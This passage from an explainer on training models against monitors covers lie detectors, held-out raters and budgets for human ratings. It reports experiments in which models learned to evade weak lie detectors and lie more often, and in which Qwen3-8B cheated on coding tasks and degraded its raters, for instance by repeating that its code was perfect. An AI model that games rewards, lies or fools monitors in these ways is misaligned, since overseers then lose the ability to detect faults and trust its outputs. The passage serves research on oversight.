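*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment that gives some evidence about when R might be high. Researchers trained models with lie detectors. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, the models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. They lied less than 25% of the time when it caught more than about 80%, or when a strong penalty kept them close to an honest original model. These figures come from one dataset and may not hold elsewhere. The post also suggests turning each detected fault into a written principle and training on that, which should teach less evasion than penalising the flagged output. For the assistant, this would mean training on the refund rule itself.

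### Held-out raters that get worse anyway

Keeping a rater out of training doesn't guarantee that it will keep working. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on programming problems where it could cheat by writing the expected answers into its code. They penalised the model according to one rater's suspicion score and observed how this affected the other raters.

Two judges, the weaker Claude Haiku 3 and the stronger DeepSeek-chat, made up four of the six raters, because each was used in two ways, rating either the output alone or the output with the model's reasoning. The other two raters were *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The researchers applied the probes to a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, so the probes could get worse only because the text had changed.

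The researchers distinguished two kinds of failure. A rater is *evaded* if it rates cheating as less suspicious than before, and *degraded* if it has become worse at telling cheating from honest work. If a rater is evaded but not degraded, a new threshold may be enough to fix the problem.

The results depended on which rater supplied the penalty:

- The model rarely managed to fool the stronger judge. Training against that judge seemed to make most of the other raters better at telling cheats from honest answers.
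- Training against the weaker judge in one form also helped the model evade its other form, and seemed to degrade the probes.
- Training against a probe degraded all the judges quite strongly, though the margins of error were wide.

In one run against the weaker judge, the model learned to repeat hundreds of times that its code was perfect. The weaker judge and the probes lost all ability to detect cheating. At the start, the stronger judge, which read both reasoning and output, rated a random cheating answer as more suspicious than a random honest answer 99.6% of the time. By the end this had fallen to 81%, because the honest answers had begun to look suspicious too.

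The researchers trained one model in one environment a few dozen times, so the individual effects are uncertain. They recommend relying on a held-out rater only if there is some empirical or theoretical reason to think that training won't degrade it. Checking it a few times during training would reveal a gradual decline, but developers who adjust the training after each check would soon be tuning the model to that rater as well.

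A rater can also become part of training by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models without anyone noticing. Redwood thinks inspecting 100 random reward inputs would probably have caught the error, and at a rate of 8% a sample that size would almost certainly include an affected episode. A previous error affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so a sample of 100 would have had at most a 1% chance of including one. To catch errors that rare, Redwood suggests changing only the reasoning in many episodes and seeing whether the reward changes.

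### Dividing the ratings

In the running example, one 90-day cycle with one retrain could use ratings as follows:

| Purpose | Ratings | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, rated by the judge | 225,000 | $2,250 |
| Confirming an alarm, rated by people | 500 | $1,000 |
| Checking flagged replies for training | 2,500 | $5,000 |
| Held out, monthly audits of unflagged replies | 1,500 | $3,000 |
| Held out, comparing the candidate with the old worker | 2,000 | $4,000 |

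More than half of the 6,500 human ratings are held out from training. If the company has to save money, it should probably cut the training ratings first. Halving them would leave it with 500 confirmed mistakes to correct instead of 1,000. Halving the ratings in the release comparison would lower the chance of detecting a real improvement from 84% to 58%. Cutting the judge's alarm would save too little money to be worthwhile.

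Once the company has decided on a release, it can move the held-out replies into the next training set and draw new ones for the next test. It can't move training ratings into a test, because the worker would then be tested on answers it was trained on. The people who rate the held-out replies shouldn't see the judge's scores, or they may repeat the judge's mistakes.

A rater should no longer count as held out once anyone trains on its scores or regularly uses them to choose the next change. It can still serve as an alarm for unrelated faults. After each retrain, people should also rate some of the new worker's replies to check whether the judge still separates good from bad. If it doesn't, the company needs a new judge, preferably one that works differently, since a newer version of the same model may share its weaknesses.

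### How many retries to allow

The shared-cause example suggests a strict limit on retraining. After one failure, there is a 90% chance that the training data are flawed. Another retrain on the same data has an 18% chance of passing, and half of the candidates that passed would be faulty, so the company would be paying $27,000 for a 9% chance of releasing a sound worker. Having an expert spend a day looking for the cause costs $240, plus $1,000 for another day of the fault. People should therefore look for the cause after the first failure. If the candidates turn out to have been independent, the company has lost only $1,240.

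The candidate may also have failed by chance. Rating another 1,000 of its replies costs $2,000, much less than retraining. The company should decide on the size of this second sample in advance and pool the two results, because retesting until the candidate passes would be no better than retraining until one does.

If the expert finds nothing wrong with the data and the pooled result still fails, one more attempt with a different random seed is reasonable. After a second failure, the company should change the data or the training method before it retrains again. An automatic pipeline needs this limit in its code, since nothing else will stop it from retraining until a faulty candidate passes. The investigator will have to read the failed replies, so the next candidate needs new test questions.
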